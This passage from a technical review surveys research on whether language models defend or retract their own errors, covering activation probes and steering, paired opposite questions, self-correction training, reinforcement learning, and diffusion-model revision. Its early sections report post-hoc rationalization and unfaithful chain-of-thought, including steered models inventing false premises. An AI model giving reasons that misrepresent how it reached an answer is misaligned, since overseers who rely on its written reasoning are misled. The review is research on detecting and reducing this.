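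| Social acceptability | 99–100% | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 81–96% | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 69–88% | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning clearly helped most of the models. This matches the difference between multiple choice and mathematics in Datta's results. On the anachronism task, the activations predicted the answer almost perfectly, but misleading reasoning changed it more than half the time, so a model that has an answer early doesn't necessarily defend it.

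Giving the same answer with and without reasoning does not prove that the reasoning is misleading. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) finds that models mostly keep the same answer when their prior belief is strong, but that unfaithful reasoning is more common when that belief is weak.

To test whether the direction w influences the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations at every token the model wrote. For every model and task, this reversed more answers than adding a random direction of the same size. In one example, a model first answered a question about Lionel Messi correctly, but when steered towards "yes", it wrote that he is a basketball player and drew the wrong conclusion from that.

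So a push inside the network can lead a model to give a false reason even when the text contains no earlier mistake to defend. In a sample of 200 reversed answers, though, an automatic grader found only 47 in which the conclusion followed from a false premise. Another 40 had true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 had both faults. Because the push continued through the whole response, it may have distorted the model's recall of facts or directly changed the final answer, as well as strengthening an early leaning.

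The findings may not extend to reasoning models. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe was much weaker on every task except anachronisms, and the push had barely more effect than a random one. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models mostly determine their answer during the written reasoning.

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) looked for an early leaning in a reasoning model that kept making the same mistake. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses and driving in 10. Letting it reason for up to 4,096 tokens helped little, although nine of the ten correct recommendations came after such reasoning.

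Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Given activations from just before the recommendation appeared, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 responses, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated text. It also answered "walk" for five of the six responses that later recommended driving, so the model may have started with the wrong answer and then corrected it through reasoning.

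This evidence is preliminary. The oracle's performance depended heavily on how Jo phrased the question. Even when the activations included the written recommendation to walk, the oracle identified it in only 2 of 16 cases when asked an open question, and in 11 when asked to choose between "walk" and "drive". The readings just before the recommendation also came after the model had written some text. At the start of the message, the oracle read "walk" in only 6 of the 16 responses that later recommended it, so the study doesn't establish that the model had chosen before writing. The model may also have overlooked where the car was, in which case it made a reasoning error rather than defending a known mistake.

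### The same answer to opposite questions

Researchers can also look for early leanings in a model's answers, without access to its activations. Arcuschin and colleagues did this by asking questions in both directions. For example, a researcher could ask whether the Brooklyn Bridge opened before the Eiffel Tower and, in a separate conversation, whether the Eiffel Tower opened before the Brooklyn Bridge. A model that answers "No" both times contradicts itself.

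The researchers wrote 4,834 such pairs about places, films, books and similar subjects. Fifteen chat and reasoning models, along with one model that had no chat training, answered each question ten times, reasoning before they answered. A pair counted as implicit post-hoc rationalization if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
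- Its answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned towards "Yes" or "No" by at least five points.
- It did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that leaning.

The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.4% for Claude Haiku 3.5. It was much lower for reasoning models, at 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. Llama 3.1 70B without chat training had a rate of 3.25%, slightly higher than the 2.09% for the related chat model Llama 3.3 70B, so a learned tendency to please users cannot fully explain the pattern.

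For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered "No" in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it wrongly answered "No" in 126 of 200. Its reasoning in the printed response was that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. In other pairs of questions, models changed a film's release date when the question was reversed.

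The researchers acknowledge another explanation. The wording of a question may affect which facts a model recalls, and those facts may then lead to the answer. A false release date would then cause the wrong answer rather than justify it afterwards. The researchers respond that the errors lean in a consistent direction, and that activations recorded before the reasoning partly predict this leaning. But a leaning towards "No" and an effect on recall could both be present before the model writes anything.

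Under either explanation, the models wrote their reasons before giving an answer, so the reasons were not justifications for an answer already in the text. Letting the models delete text would not have removed the cause.

This also leaves the cause of the errors unclear in Zhang's experiment, in which the models opened with "Yes" or "No" and then made false claims. The opening word may have caused those claims, or an earlier leaning may have caused both the word and the claims. Having the model continue from each opening would separate these possibilities, because the activations before the first word would be the same either way.

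### Models that interrupt themselves

A model's earlier text can also prompt it to correct itself. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, pushed models off topic by adding the direction for an unrelated concept to their activations at every token. They asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while pushing it towards "body positions". It began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. A grading model gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75, even though the push continued throughout.

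The researchers call this endogenous steering resistance. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered responses, and in about half of these the final attempt was better than the first, for an overall rate of 3.8%. The four smaller models they tested stayed below 1%. In 7,892 responses without steering, they found no restarts.

A control experiment showed that the written text plays a large part in this, because off-topic text was enough to trigger a correction without steering. McKenzie and colleagues placed an off-topic opening in the model's message and let it continue unsteered. It tried to correct itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of these attempts succeeded. Steering reduced the rate to 2% to 3%, and only about half of those attempts succeeded.

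Instructing the model to stop and get back on track if it went off topic raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, while switching off 26 internal features associated with self-correction lowered the rate to 5.5%. Training the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but no more successfully.

The text that the model writes after a restart explains only part of the improvement that follows. When the researchers gave the steered model an on-topic opening of the same length, it improved only about half as much as it did after natural restarts, so some other process in the network also seems to help the model stay on topic.

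Even with the added instruction, Llama-3.3-70B failed to restart in more than two-thirds of its responses. The study counted only explicit restarts, so it would have missed any unannounced return to the topic. It also tested whether models detect irrelevant text, not false claims. A false opening date for the Brooklyn Bridge fits the sentence around it, unlike a passage about body positions in an explanation of probability.

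## Training left-to-right models to take back errors

Fine-tuning experiments by Tsui and by Yang and Jia suggest that training can make a model withdraw more of its errors while it still writes from left to right. If so, generation order alone cannot explain why models defend their errors, though it could still make corrections harder to learn.

Evidence that a model has learned to take back errors has to show what it does after making one. Higher accuracy is not enough, because a model can also become more accurate by making fewer initial mistakes.

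### Adding corrected mistakes to the training data

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models from scratch on computer-generated word problems. Each problem lists relations between quantities and asks for one quantity, such as the number of backpacks in a school. Each sentence of a solution gives the calculation for one quantity. The arithmetic is easy, so the hard part is choosing the order of the steps. The models' most common mistake is to start calculating a quantity before they have the values it depends on.

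The researchers inserted such mistakes into correct solutions to create what they call retry data. At the start of each sentence, a program had a fixed probability of adding the name of a quantity that the model could not calculate yet, followed by a special token meaning "go back". The wrong name stays in the text, so the model learns to withdraw it rather than delete it.

The insertions make solutions longer. Ye and colleagues gave every model the same number of training tokens for a fair comparison, so models trained on retry data saw fewer problems. They tested the models on problems with more operations than any in training. The table shows accuracy when the question comes at the end of the problem. The averages also cover easier problems and problems that start with the question.

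| Chance of an inserted error | 23 operations | 32 operations | Average, all tests | Average with errors masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7% | 84.0% | 91.8% | – |
| 5% | 83.9% | 86.9% | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 87.2% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 91.7% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| 50% | 93.6% | 93.9% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

Masking leaves the wrong names out of the training objective so that the model does not learn to write them. It made almost no difference to average accuracy. Even with a 20% chance of an inserted error, a correct step is still the most likely continuation. Models trained at that rate went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, while models trained at 50% without masking went back two to four times.

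Ye and colleagues also tested letting a model erase its errors. They took a model trained only on error-free solutions and trained a detector to tell from the model's activations whether it could calculate a quantity yet. The detector was 99% accurate overall but caught only about 60% of the model's actual mistakes. Whenever the detector flagged a sentence, the program deleted that sentence and had the model write a new one. Accuracy on the 23-operation problems rose from 78% to 80%, compared with about 95% for the best model trained on retry data. The obstacle was finding the errors, since erasing would have helped much more with a perfect detector.

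The experiment measures accuracy, not false justifications, and some of the improvement may come from making fewer mistakes. This is supported by a variant in which Ye and colleagues replaced the real mistakes with steps from later in the same solution, which were sometimes valid where they were inserted. Inserting these steps at a 20% rate raised accuracy on the 23-operation problems to 91%, almost as high as with real mistakes. They suggest that such data teaches the model not to skip steps.

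Fine-tuning worked less well. The researchers took models trained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned them on retry data with LoRA, a method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Accuracy on the 23-operation problems was then between 63% and 79%, at best a very small improvement. Adjusting all the parameters raised it to 88%, but this took as much additional training as the model had already received. Ye and colleagues conclude that developers should include corrections in pretraining.

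Tsui successfully fine-tuned Llama on only 5,306 examples, which seems to contradict this. A likely reason is that Llama had already been trained on a great deal of ordinary text, including some in which people correct themselves. Fine-tuning could then make Llama use an existing skill more often, whereas Ye's models had been trained on text without corrections.

### Rewarding only the final answer

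Reinforcement learning can produce backtracking without any written examples of it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how its researchers trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, in this way. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 responses to each of 32 questions whose answers a program can check.
2. The program rewards each response for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. It does not assess the reasoning.
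3. The program compares the reward rᵢ of each response with the rewards of the other responses to the same question:

   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

4. Training makes the tokens of a response more probable if Aᵢ is positive and less probable if it is negative, within limits that keep the model from changing too fast.

Suppose four of the 16 responses are right, and a right response gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Then A is about 1.7 for the right responses and −0.6 for the wrong ones. If a right response starts with a mistake, continues with "Wait" and then reaches the correct answer, both the mistake and "Wait" get the full 1.7. But mistakes appear more often in wrong responses, so training over many questions discourages them. "Wait" becomes more common after a mistake if responses that contain it succeed more often than responses that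 carry on without it. Training can only reinforce "Wait" if the model already writes it occasionally.

This reward is the same whether the model openly retracts an error or switches to the right answer without explanation. It also doesn't discourage needless checks of an answer that is already right, because the model gets the same reward with or without them.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek's researchers counted ten words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that the total rose to five to seven times its starting level. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. But the responses were also getting longer, and the researchers doubled the maximum length at about step 8,200. The counts alone do not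 show that the model reflected more often in a given length of text, or that its reflections corrected any errors.

*DeepSeek-R1* prints one "aha moment", in which the model interrupts its work on an equation with "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts again. The printed steps before the interruption contain no mistake, and the excerpt ends while the model is repeating them. R1 itself learned from thousands of written examples of reasoning before its reinforcement learning, so its backtracking may come from both.

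### How often a second look changes the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, including R1. They used another language model to mark each possible final answer in a solution, and called the text between one answer and the next a reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged or restated a correct answer in a different form. Usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

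The 2% figure understates how often the models correct a wrong answer, because many reflections follow an answer that is already right. If a model's first answers are right 80% of the time and its final answers 83%, it has corrected at least 15% of its wrong first answers. The method also misses any error that a model corrects before it states an answer. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) counts reflections throughout the reasoning and judges 30% to 40% of them valid.

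Checks after an answer can be very shallow. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that most checks repeated the earlier reasoning. In the solutions it examined, R1 corrected only five wrong answers through these checks, and all five corrections concerned formatting. QwQ, another reasoning model, corrected none and replaced three right answers with wrong ones.

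Chen and colleagues then took 62 wrong answers that these models had failed to correct. They cut off the text after the first wrong answer and prompted the model to look for the cause of the error, consider what it could have done differently and change its strategy. The models corrected 43 of the 62 answers, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain all of the original failures. However, a plain second attempt might also have fixed some of the answers, and the prompt implied that the first answer was wrong. A newer model, MiniMax-M2, monitored its own work more effectively without such prompting.

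d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy within the reasoning. They trained three models of 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning and analyzed more than a million responses from different stages of training. Only 6.3% contained a change of strategy, and such changes did not become more common as training went on. For the smallest model, responses with a change were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the rest.

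That comparison makes changes of strategy look more harmful than they are. About 83% of the smallest model's changes came from a sliding-block puzzle that it almost never solved, whether or not it changed strategy. In mathematics, accuracy was 14% with a change and 33% without, but the gap shrank to about eight percentage points when the researchers compared responses to the same problem. The remaining gap may exist because a model changes its strategy when the response is already going badly. To find out whether the change itself hurts, researchers would have to continue the same unfinished response with and without it.

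The training runs also lasted at most 1,000 steps. R1-Zero, a far larger model, hardly used the word "wait" in its first 4,000 steps. The two studies therefore do not contradict each other on whether reinforcement learning produces backtracking.

Most of the benefit of training seems to come from better first answers. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger one, while the contribution of later reflections grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

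They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on solutions cut off after anywhere from one to six stated answers, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Training on solutions with six answers led to accuracy about four points higher than training on solutions with one, but again almost all of the improvement came from the models' first answers being right more often. In another test, the share of training solutions that corrected a wrong answer ranged from none to all, with no clear effect on how often the models corrected their own wrong answers. In every version, the answer after a wrong one was right only 4% to 6% of the time.

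This seems to conflict with the results of Ye and Tsui, but the solutions without a corrected final answer came from a reasoning model, which may well have corrected smaller mistakes in them. Both kinds of text in this experiment therefore probably contain corrections, whereas Ye compared text with corrections to text without any.

### Practicing on failed openings

*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* gives more direct evidence on recovery. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a model little from questions it almost always gets right, because if all 16 responses are right, every advantage Aᵢ is zero. The researchers trained on these questions by having the model continue from the opening part of one of its rare wrong responses.

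They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had been trained to reason on R1's responses. They sampled 128 responses to each of 7,500 mathematics questions and selected the 2,147 questions with one to seven wrong responses. For each of these questions, they took one wrong response, cut it at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length, and kept the opening from which the model recovered closest to half the time. They then trained the model to continue from these openings. Because each opening is part of the prompt, training rewards only what the model writes after it, not the mistake it contains.

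To test recovery, the researchers gave each model the openings of its own wrong responses to 131 new questions and had it continue. Accuracy fell as the openings grew from 10% to 90% of the response, but more slowly for the models trained on failed openings. The table gives accuracy for openings that were 30% of the response.

| Extra training | No opening | Opening of a wrong response | Opening of a correct response |
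|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| The same questions without openings | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| Questions of medium difficulty | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Failed openings, matched for difficulty | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Failed openings, always cut halfway | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

Training on failed openings made the model recover from bad openings more often, even though it still could not erase anything. Training on medium-difficulty questions raised accuracy on answers written from scratch by about as much, but did not improve recovery.

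Models that had practiced on failed openings also benefited less from good ones, gaining only about 12 points compared with 20 for the original model. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers chose the openings, because a model that recovers from more of its weak openings has more of them among its correct responses. But the researchers suspect that the model also abandons correct reasoning more often.

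The scores count right answers, so they do not show whether the model said the opening was wrong or worked around it. The experiment also covers only one small model and one subject.

### What extra retractions cost

A model that reconsiders its answers will sometimes abandon a right one. Let A be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that reconsidering corrects, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

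(1 − A) × r − A × s

The more accurate a model is, the more harm false retractions can do. If 95% of its first answers are right, r must be more than 19 times s for reconsidering to help.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro measured both kinds of change by asking the smallest model the same questions again with a sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". In mathematics, 50,574 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong, and accuracy rose from 32% to 41%. Given how many answers were right to begin with, both r and s come to about 23%. The model was no more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, and it improved only because most of its first answers were wrong. A model with the same r and s whose first answers were right 80% of the time would lose about 14 points.

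Training can make a model more selective about which answers it reconsiders. *REIN* (2026) trains a model to reflect on a draft answer and to abstain if the draft is unreliable. The model spoiled only 22 of 2,454 right drafts (0.9%), but it corrected only 82 of 747 wrong ones (11.0%).

Training data that withdraws correct statements can also lower a model's accuracy. When Ye and colleagues raised the rate of fake mistakes to 50%, accuracy on the 23-operation problems fell to 61%, compared with 78% for a model trained on data without mistakes.

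Reflection also makes responses longer, even when it changes nothing. Kang and colleagues trained a system to stop Qwen3-8B after its first or third stated answer, depending on the question. This saved about a quarter of the tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 81.8%, so some of the checks were useful. A reader can't easily tell which ones, because a check that repeats the original reasoning looks much like one that tests it.

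Models don't always backtrack when it would help. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) changed the first word of the reasoning in models trained on R1's responses. Starting with "Okay" usually led to long reasoning with backtracking, while "To" led to a short, direct solution. Backtracking improved accuracy by up to 60% on arithmetic in unusual number systems, such as 6 + 3 in base 7, but the models mostly answered these problems directly when the first word wasn't changed. On questions about capital cities, they tended to reason at length, although they were more accurate when they answered directly.

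## How diffusion models revise text, and how well they find errors

Some diffusion models can revise text they have already written, which makes them a natural test of whether models defend their errors because they can't erase them. Researchers have made revision possible in several ways, but finding the words that need changing has proved harder.

### Filling in the blanks

A masked diffusion model learns from texts in which a program has blanked out some of the tokens. For each text, the program draws a masking rate between 0 and 1 at random and blanks each token with that probability. The network then estimates which token belongs in each position. Training minimizes

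L = − Σ log p(xᵢ | z), summed over the blanked positions i

where z is the partly blanked text and xᵢ is the original token at position i. If the network gives the right token a probability of 50% at one blank, that blank adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss. Its predictions at visible positions add nothing, as Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*. Training therefore gives the network no direct lesson in recognizing a wrong token that is already in the text.

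During generation, the program keeps the network's most confident predictions at each step. Suppose a model has six positions in which to say whether the Brooklyn Bridge opened before the Eiffel Tower, and it fills two per step:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ▢ | ▢ | ▢ | ▢ | ▢ | ▢ |
| First | No | ▢ | ▢ | bridge | ▢ | ▢ |
| Second | No | , | the | bridge | ▢ | ▢ |
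| Third | No | , | the | bridge | opened | first |

Once the rest of the sentence is filled in, the network might give "Yes" a 95% probability in the first position. The program ignores this because it uses the network's predictions only where there is a blank. *Don't Settle Too Early* (Huang, Wang et al., 2025) traces the problem to the method's assumption that every visible token is correct. The finished answer contradicts itself, and no blanks remain for a retraction. With more blanks, the model could write one, as a left-to-right model can.

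Filling several positions at once also causes contradictions that left-to-right generation avoids. Suppose a model gives "Yes, the bridge opened first" a probability of 60% and "No, the bridge opened later" 40%. If it samples the first and last words in the same step, it picks each independently and produces a contradictory pair with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%. If it samples one word and then conditions the other on it, it never does. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of "she sell", a mixture of "she sells" and "they sell". Much of the work on revision in diffusion models aims to fix such errors so that models can fill more positions per step and run faster.

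### Blanking tokens again

*ReMDM*, the method from *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (2025), remasks tokens at random, giving every visible token the same probability of becoming a blank at each step. If a text has 95 right tokens and five wrong ones, and the probability is 10%, one step blanks an average of 9.5 right tokens and 0.5 wrong ones. The model usually restores the right tokens, but refilling them takes time.

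Huang and colleagues built RemeDi, a model that learns which tokens to blank. A second part of the network gives each position a confidence score. At each step, the program keeps a set number of the highest-scoring positions and blanks the rest, including tokens it filled earlier. The set number rises until no blanks remain.

To train the score, the researchers blanked some tokens in each text and replaced up to 10% of the others with random ones. The target was 1 for an original token, 0 for a random one, and, for a blank, the probability the network assigned to the right token. They then used reinforcement learning to reward good final answers. In one example, RemeDi writes "left for the pies", then blanks "left" and replaces it with "used".

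RemeDi scored 89.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 78.3% for LLaDA, the model it started from. Most of this gain cannot come from the remasking training alone. Huang and colleagues compared fine-tuning with and without it on the same data, and found that it added 0.5 to 2.6 percentage points on four benchmarks. RemeDi also revised more on harder problems, but solved fewer of them. In each block of 32 tokens, it blanked about nine tokens on the easiest level of a mathematics benchmark and 14 on the hardest, while its accuracy fell from 86% to 19%.

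The random replacements used to train RemeDi look little like a model's real mistakes. PRISM, the method in *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction* (2025), uses the model's own predictions as the errors instead. The paper proves that a scorer minimizes the training loss when it gives the true probability that each token is the original one, given the context provided in training. A real network may not reach that minimum. Even an exact score would measure whether a token matches the training text, which is not always the same as whether it is true.

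In *BackPlay*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) leave the text generator unchanged and train a small added network to find its errors. They have the generator predict tokens while much of the text is blank, then put these predictions into a version of the text with fewer blanks. This teaches the network to spot early guesses that no longer fit. During generation, the network checks the text every few steps and blanks a few tokens whose estimated chance of being wrong exceeds a threshold.

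Liu and colleagues compared this with random remasking and with an otherwise identical scorer trained on random words. The table shows the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter version of LLaDA on GSM8K.

| Tokens filled per step | No revision | Random remasking | Scorer trained on random words | BackPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.4% | 75.8% | 75.7% | 76.7% |
| 2 | 70.3% | 72.0% | 70.7% | 74.3% |
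| 3 | 61.3% | 66.6% | 63.6% | 70.8% |
| 4 | 56.2% | 63.1% | 58.4% | 67.5% |
| 5 | 47.7% | 51.1% | 49.4% | 59.5% |

BackPlay adds 11 points when the model fills four tokens per step. When the model fills one token per step, as a left-to-right model does, BackPlay adds only 1.3 points, even though its revisions raise the average number of passes through the network from 160 to 246. BackPlay therefore mostly repairs errors caused by filling several positions at once.

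The scorer trained on random words did worse than random remasking. It needed about as many passes as the model without revision, so it apparently blanked very few tokens. Learning to spot obviously misplaced words seems to be poor preparation for finding a model's own plausible mistakes.

### Overwriting tokens

LLaDA2.1, which Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLaDA2.1*, can replace a visible token directly. At each step, the network finds the most probable token v for every position. The program then applies two rules:

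- If the position is blank and the probability of v exceeds a first threshold, write v.
- If the position holds a different token and the probability of v exceeds a second threshold, replace that token with v.

Bie and colleagues trained LLaDA2.1 to fill blanks and to restore tokens they had replaced at random. They use overwriting mainly to gain speed. In its fast mode, the larger version of LLaDA2.1 produces 5.9 tokens per pass with an average score of 72.3, while its predecessor produces 3.1 with a score of 72.4. They also say that left-to-right models suffer less from exposure bias and can correct themselves through long written reasoning. On their account, revision makes up for a weakness of parallel generation and is not an advantage over left-to-right models.

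The second rule changes a token only if the network gives a particular replacement a high probability. *Targeted Remasking* (Yao, 2026) shows how this can leave an obvious error in place. In the sentence "He felt very purple", the smaller LLaDA2.1 model gave "purple" a probability of 0.002%, a clear sign that the word was wrong. But "purple" stayed because replacements such as "sad" (12%) and "happy" (11%) were far below the 50% threshold.

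*Remask, Don't Replace* (Yao, 2026) proposes an alternative that blanks any token whose own probability falls below a threshold and lets the model fill it again later, with no further training. This changes both how suspect tokens are found and how they are handled. To separate the effects of the two changes, the paper tests each way of finding suspect tokens with each way of handling them. Without any revision, the model scored 86.6% on GSM8K.

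| When a token counts as suspect | Overwrite it | Blank it |
|---|---|---|
| Another token has a high probability | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| The token itself has a low probability | 89.4% | 91.1% |

Neither change alone makes much difference, but together they add 1.6 points. A low probability doesn't show what the right token is, so overwriting a token when its probability is low often means guessing. The combined method improved scores on 15 of 17 benchmarks but needed two to three times as many passes. It changed accuracy by −0.3 points on Dream-7B and +0.1 points on LLaDA-8B, neither of which had been trained in correction.

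Random remasking reached 91.3% in the same experiment when it could blank each token up to eight times, but it took about five times as many passes as the targeted method. A model that can't locate its errors can therefore compensate by retrying nearly every token, if it has enough time.

*Targeted Remasking* also examines LLaDA2.1's failures on CMATH, a set of Chinese school mathematics problems. In 79.9% of the failures, the reasoning was right but the final answer was garbled. Blanking suspect tokens repaired 59.4% of these cases and raised the overall score by 5.9 points. In *Remask, Don't Replace*, however, the gain on CMATH was only 0.1 points, so the problem may depend heavily on the settings. When a wrong answer follows correct reasoning, the model has left a contradiction uncorrected rather than adapted its reasons to fit the answer.

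### Random tokens instead of blanks

A third approach, uniform-state diffusion, corrupts training texts with random tokens from the vocabulary instead of blanks. The model has to identify which tokens are noise as well as predict what should replace them. Since any token might be noise, the model can change any token at any step.

GIDD, an early method of this kind, mixes random tokens with blanks. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) modifies it to control the two kinds of noise separately. The modified method, SCDD, blanks a token at time t with probability 1 − γ. A token that isn't blanked keeps its original value with probability ρ and otherwise becomes a random token. With γ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.9, 20% of the tokens are blanked, 72% are kept and 8% are replaced with random ones. Generation reverses this process. SCDD always replaces a token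 in one step, whereas GIDD sometimes has to blank it first.

Wang and colleagues tested SCDD at the scale of GPT-2. In the sample they print, one step repairs broken wording, changing "haveulhu a report" to "have received a report" and "an COMM to ESPN" to "an email to ESPN". The step doesn't change a very odd claim in the same sentence, that a football club has a "seventh deaf head coach".

DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in June 2026, is a much larger uniform-state model. It starts with a "canvas" of 256 random tokens and refines them all together. According to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, a correct token keeps a high probability from step to step. If the surrounding text changes and a token's probability drops below a threshold, the program replaces the token with a new random one for the network to correct. This re-noising serves the same purpose as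 turning a token back into a blank.

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) recommends an entropy threshold of 0.1 for selecting tokens. Entropy measures how widely the network spreads its probability over different tokens, so at this threshold the network has to be fairly certain. The network stops generating a canvas once the entropy is very low, or after 48 steps at most. It takes about 12 steps on average, or roughly 20 tokens per pass.

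DiffusionGemma can revise only the canvas it is working on, which holds around 190 words. Once it finishes a canvas, it processes the text again from left to right, stores the result as context and starts a new one. The model could change a wrong "No" at the start of its answer while it is still working on the first canvas, but after that it would have to retract the "No" openly, like any left-to-right model.

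LLaDA2.1 normally works in even shorter blocks of 32 tokens, or about 24 words. It also has a mode that can return to earlier blocks and revise them based on later ones. Bie and colleagues report that the model scores higher in this mode, especially on reasoning and code, but runs somewhat slower.

Researchers have not settled whether random tokens work better than blanks when a model writes in blocks. Deschenaux (2026) trained the same kind of model both ways in *BlockGen*. Random tokens gave better text with the standard sampling method, especially when the model took few steps, but blanks gave slightly higher accuracy on GSM8K with blocks of 16 tokens. *One Block Ahead* (2026) describes DiffusionGemma as the only known language model that combines random tokens with left-to-right blocks, so there is little to compare it with at full scale.

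Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by fine-tuning Gemma 4, a left-to-right model, and DiffusionGemma can still generate from left to right with only slightly lower performance. Researchers could therefore use it to compare diffusion and left-to-right generation with the same weights, and therefore the same stored knowledge.

### Finding one wrong token in a program

Zhang, Peng and colleagues use their Code Revision Benchmark to test directly whether a model can find an error. They take working programs from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks, and from extended versions of both. They then replace one to five tokens with others of the same kind and length, swapping an operator for another operator, a name for another name from the program, or a number for another number. In a function that checks for prime numbers, for example, they change "n < 2" to "n < 0". They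 keep an altered program only if it fails its tests.

They first measured how well three ordinary masked diffusion models could locate a single wrong token in a program. Each model reads the whole program and assigns a probability to the token in each position. If it locates the error well, the wrong token should have the lowest probability.

| Model | Wrong token ranks lowest | Wrong token among the lowest five | Programs repaired after one round |
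|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B | 9% | 59% | 78% |
| LLaDA-8B | 18% | 77% | 55% |
| Open-dCoder-0.5B | 15% | 51% | 14% |

The repair procedure blanked every token with a probability of 90% or less and had the model fill the blanks. Dream ranked errors worst but repaired the most programs. This is possible because the wrong token only has to be among those blanked, however many right ones are blanked too, and a model that is good at refilling blanks can fill them all correctly. The low rates in the first column therefore show that the models cannot locate the error, but they don't rule out repair.

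Blanking correct tokens is risky, though. After four rounds, the share of programs that Dream repaired had fallen from 78% to 73%, while the other two models had improved. Zhang, Peng and colleagues attribute the limited results to models overwriting correct tokens and leaving the errors in place.

Their remedy is to change the training loss. They blank some tokens as usual and replace 10% of the visible ones with random wrong tokens. The new loss is

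L = L_mask + 0.1 × L_wrong

Here L_mask is the average loss over the blanks, and L_wrong is the average of −log p(xᵢ | z) over the wrong visible tokens. To reduce L_wrong, the network has to give a high probability to the original token, which leaves little for the wrong token that replaced it. Correct visible tokens still add nothing to the loss.

To isolate the effect of the loss, the researchers fine-tuned LLaDA-8B for 2,000 steps on the same data with either the ordinary loss or the new one. The second column below covers HumanEval only, and the others cover all four collections.

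| Fine-tuning | Wrong token ranks lowest | Repaired after one round | Repaired after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 55% | 60% |
| Ordinary loss | 15% | 60% | 61% |
| New loss | 61% | 73% | 62% |

Ordinary training did not make the model better at locating the error in these programs, but the new loss more than tripled how often it found the error. The advantage in repairs nearly disappeared after four rounds. Much of that drop occurred because the model tended to insert a code-block marker into the first line, and the scoring rule then treated the program as empty.

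The smallest model improved too. Over three training runs with each loss, it repaired 29% of programs after four rounds with the new loss and 24% with the ordinary one. Adding correct visible tokens to the loss removed the benefit of further rounds in this model. The model then became confident about more positions, apparently including some with wrong tokens, and fewer errors fell below the 90% threshold.

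Random errors might be easy to recognize because no model would write them, so the researchers rebuilt the benchmark with wrong tokens from the original model's five most probable choices. The new loss still helped, but its advantage fell by about half in ranking the wrong token lowest and by about a quarter in repairs after four rounds.

The new loss did not help when a model had written the faulty program itself. These programs differed from the reference solution by a median of 59 tokens, and hardly any version could repair them. Blanking and refilling keeps the text the same length, so a model cannot add a missing line this way. It also cannot fix a wrong approach by correcting a few tokens.

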